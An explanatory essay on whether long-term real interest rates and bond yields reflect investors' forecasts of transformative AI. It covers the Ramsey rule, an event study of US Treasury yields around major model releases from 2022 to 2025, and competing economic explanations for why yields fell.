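The bond market is much larger than any prediction market, and every saver in it faces a version of Yudkowsky's choice between money now and money later. If people expect to be far richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save today, and if they expect to be dead by then, they have none. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that either belief should push up long-term real interest rates, and that bond prices therefore contain a forecast of AI.

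The textbook version is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *m* is the yearly chance of death, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Chow and colleagues define the good outcome as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and the bad one as extinction. If *γ* were 1 and investors were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate would rise by 28 percentage points. For the bad outcome, if investors in general shared Colbourn's view that the chance of surviving five years was about even, a lender would need a promise of double her money over five years, or about 15% a year, to break even on average.

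When Chow and colleagues first posted the argument in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or the market was badly wrong. To support the link with growth, they compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before higher growth, though they acknowledged that the data points overlap and show only a correlation. They preferred bonds to shares because the two outcomes push share prices in opposite directions.

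Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for the effect directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Their July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US government bond yields fell after these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if investors had learned from the releases that transformative AI was closer.

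To check whether the fall in yields was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they got a *p*-value of 0.04 for the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 0.13 for 30 days. They then sorted the releases by whether the crowd's median date for AGI on Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around that time. Yields fell significantly around the first group (*p*-values of 0.007 and 0.04) but didn't change significantly around the second.

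The sample is small. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, and leaving out certain combinations of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant. But the direction was the same in each of the three calendar periods tested, and after controlling for economic news. I would treat this as reasonable evidence that investors react to AI releases, and weaker evidence of how much they react.

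Nobody has established why yields fell. In the simplest model, each release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that estimate adds up to 2.9 points, so investors must have started with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year. Andrews and Farboodi find the totals surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

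Several economists have suggested how good news about AI could lower rates:

- AI might enrich shareholders while threatening the wages of the people who buy safe bonds. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of this, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
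- Ricardo Caballero argues that the gains would go to wealthy households, which save more of what they have, and their extra saving would push rates down.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts against this.

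Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different difficulty, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only brings more of the same goods, an extra dollar will matter less to people once they are richer. If it also brings new things worth buying, such as a treatment for ageing, people might want to save for them, and rates needn't rise. The type of release could matter too. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of models whose inner workings anyone could download.

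The extinction half of the argument also depends on people who fear extinction saving less, and there is little sign that they do. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. Colbourn planned to keep about half his money for the long term because he thought he had about an even chance of needing it.

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026). Because models predict that rates could move in either direction, low rates are only weak evidence against AGI by 2029. They are weaker still against Kurzweil's version, because a machine could meet his definition of AGI without making the economy grow by 30% a year. An investor who agreed with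 him about 2029 but expected companies to take another ten years to put the machines to work would have no reason to expect growth that fast before the late 2030s.
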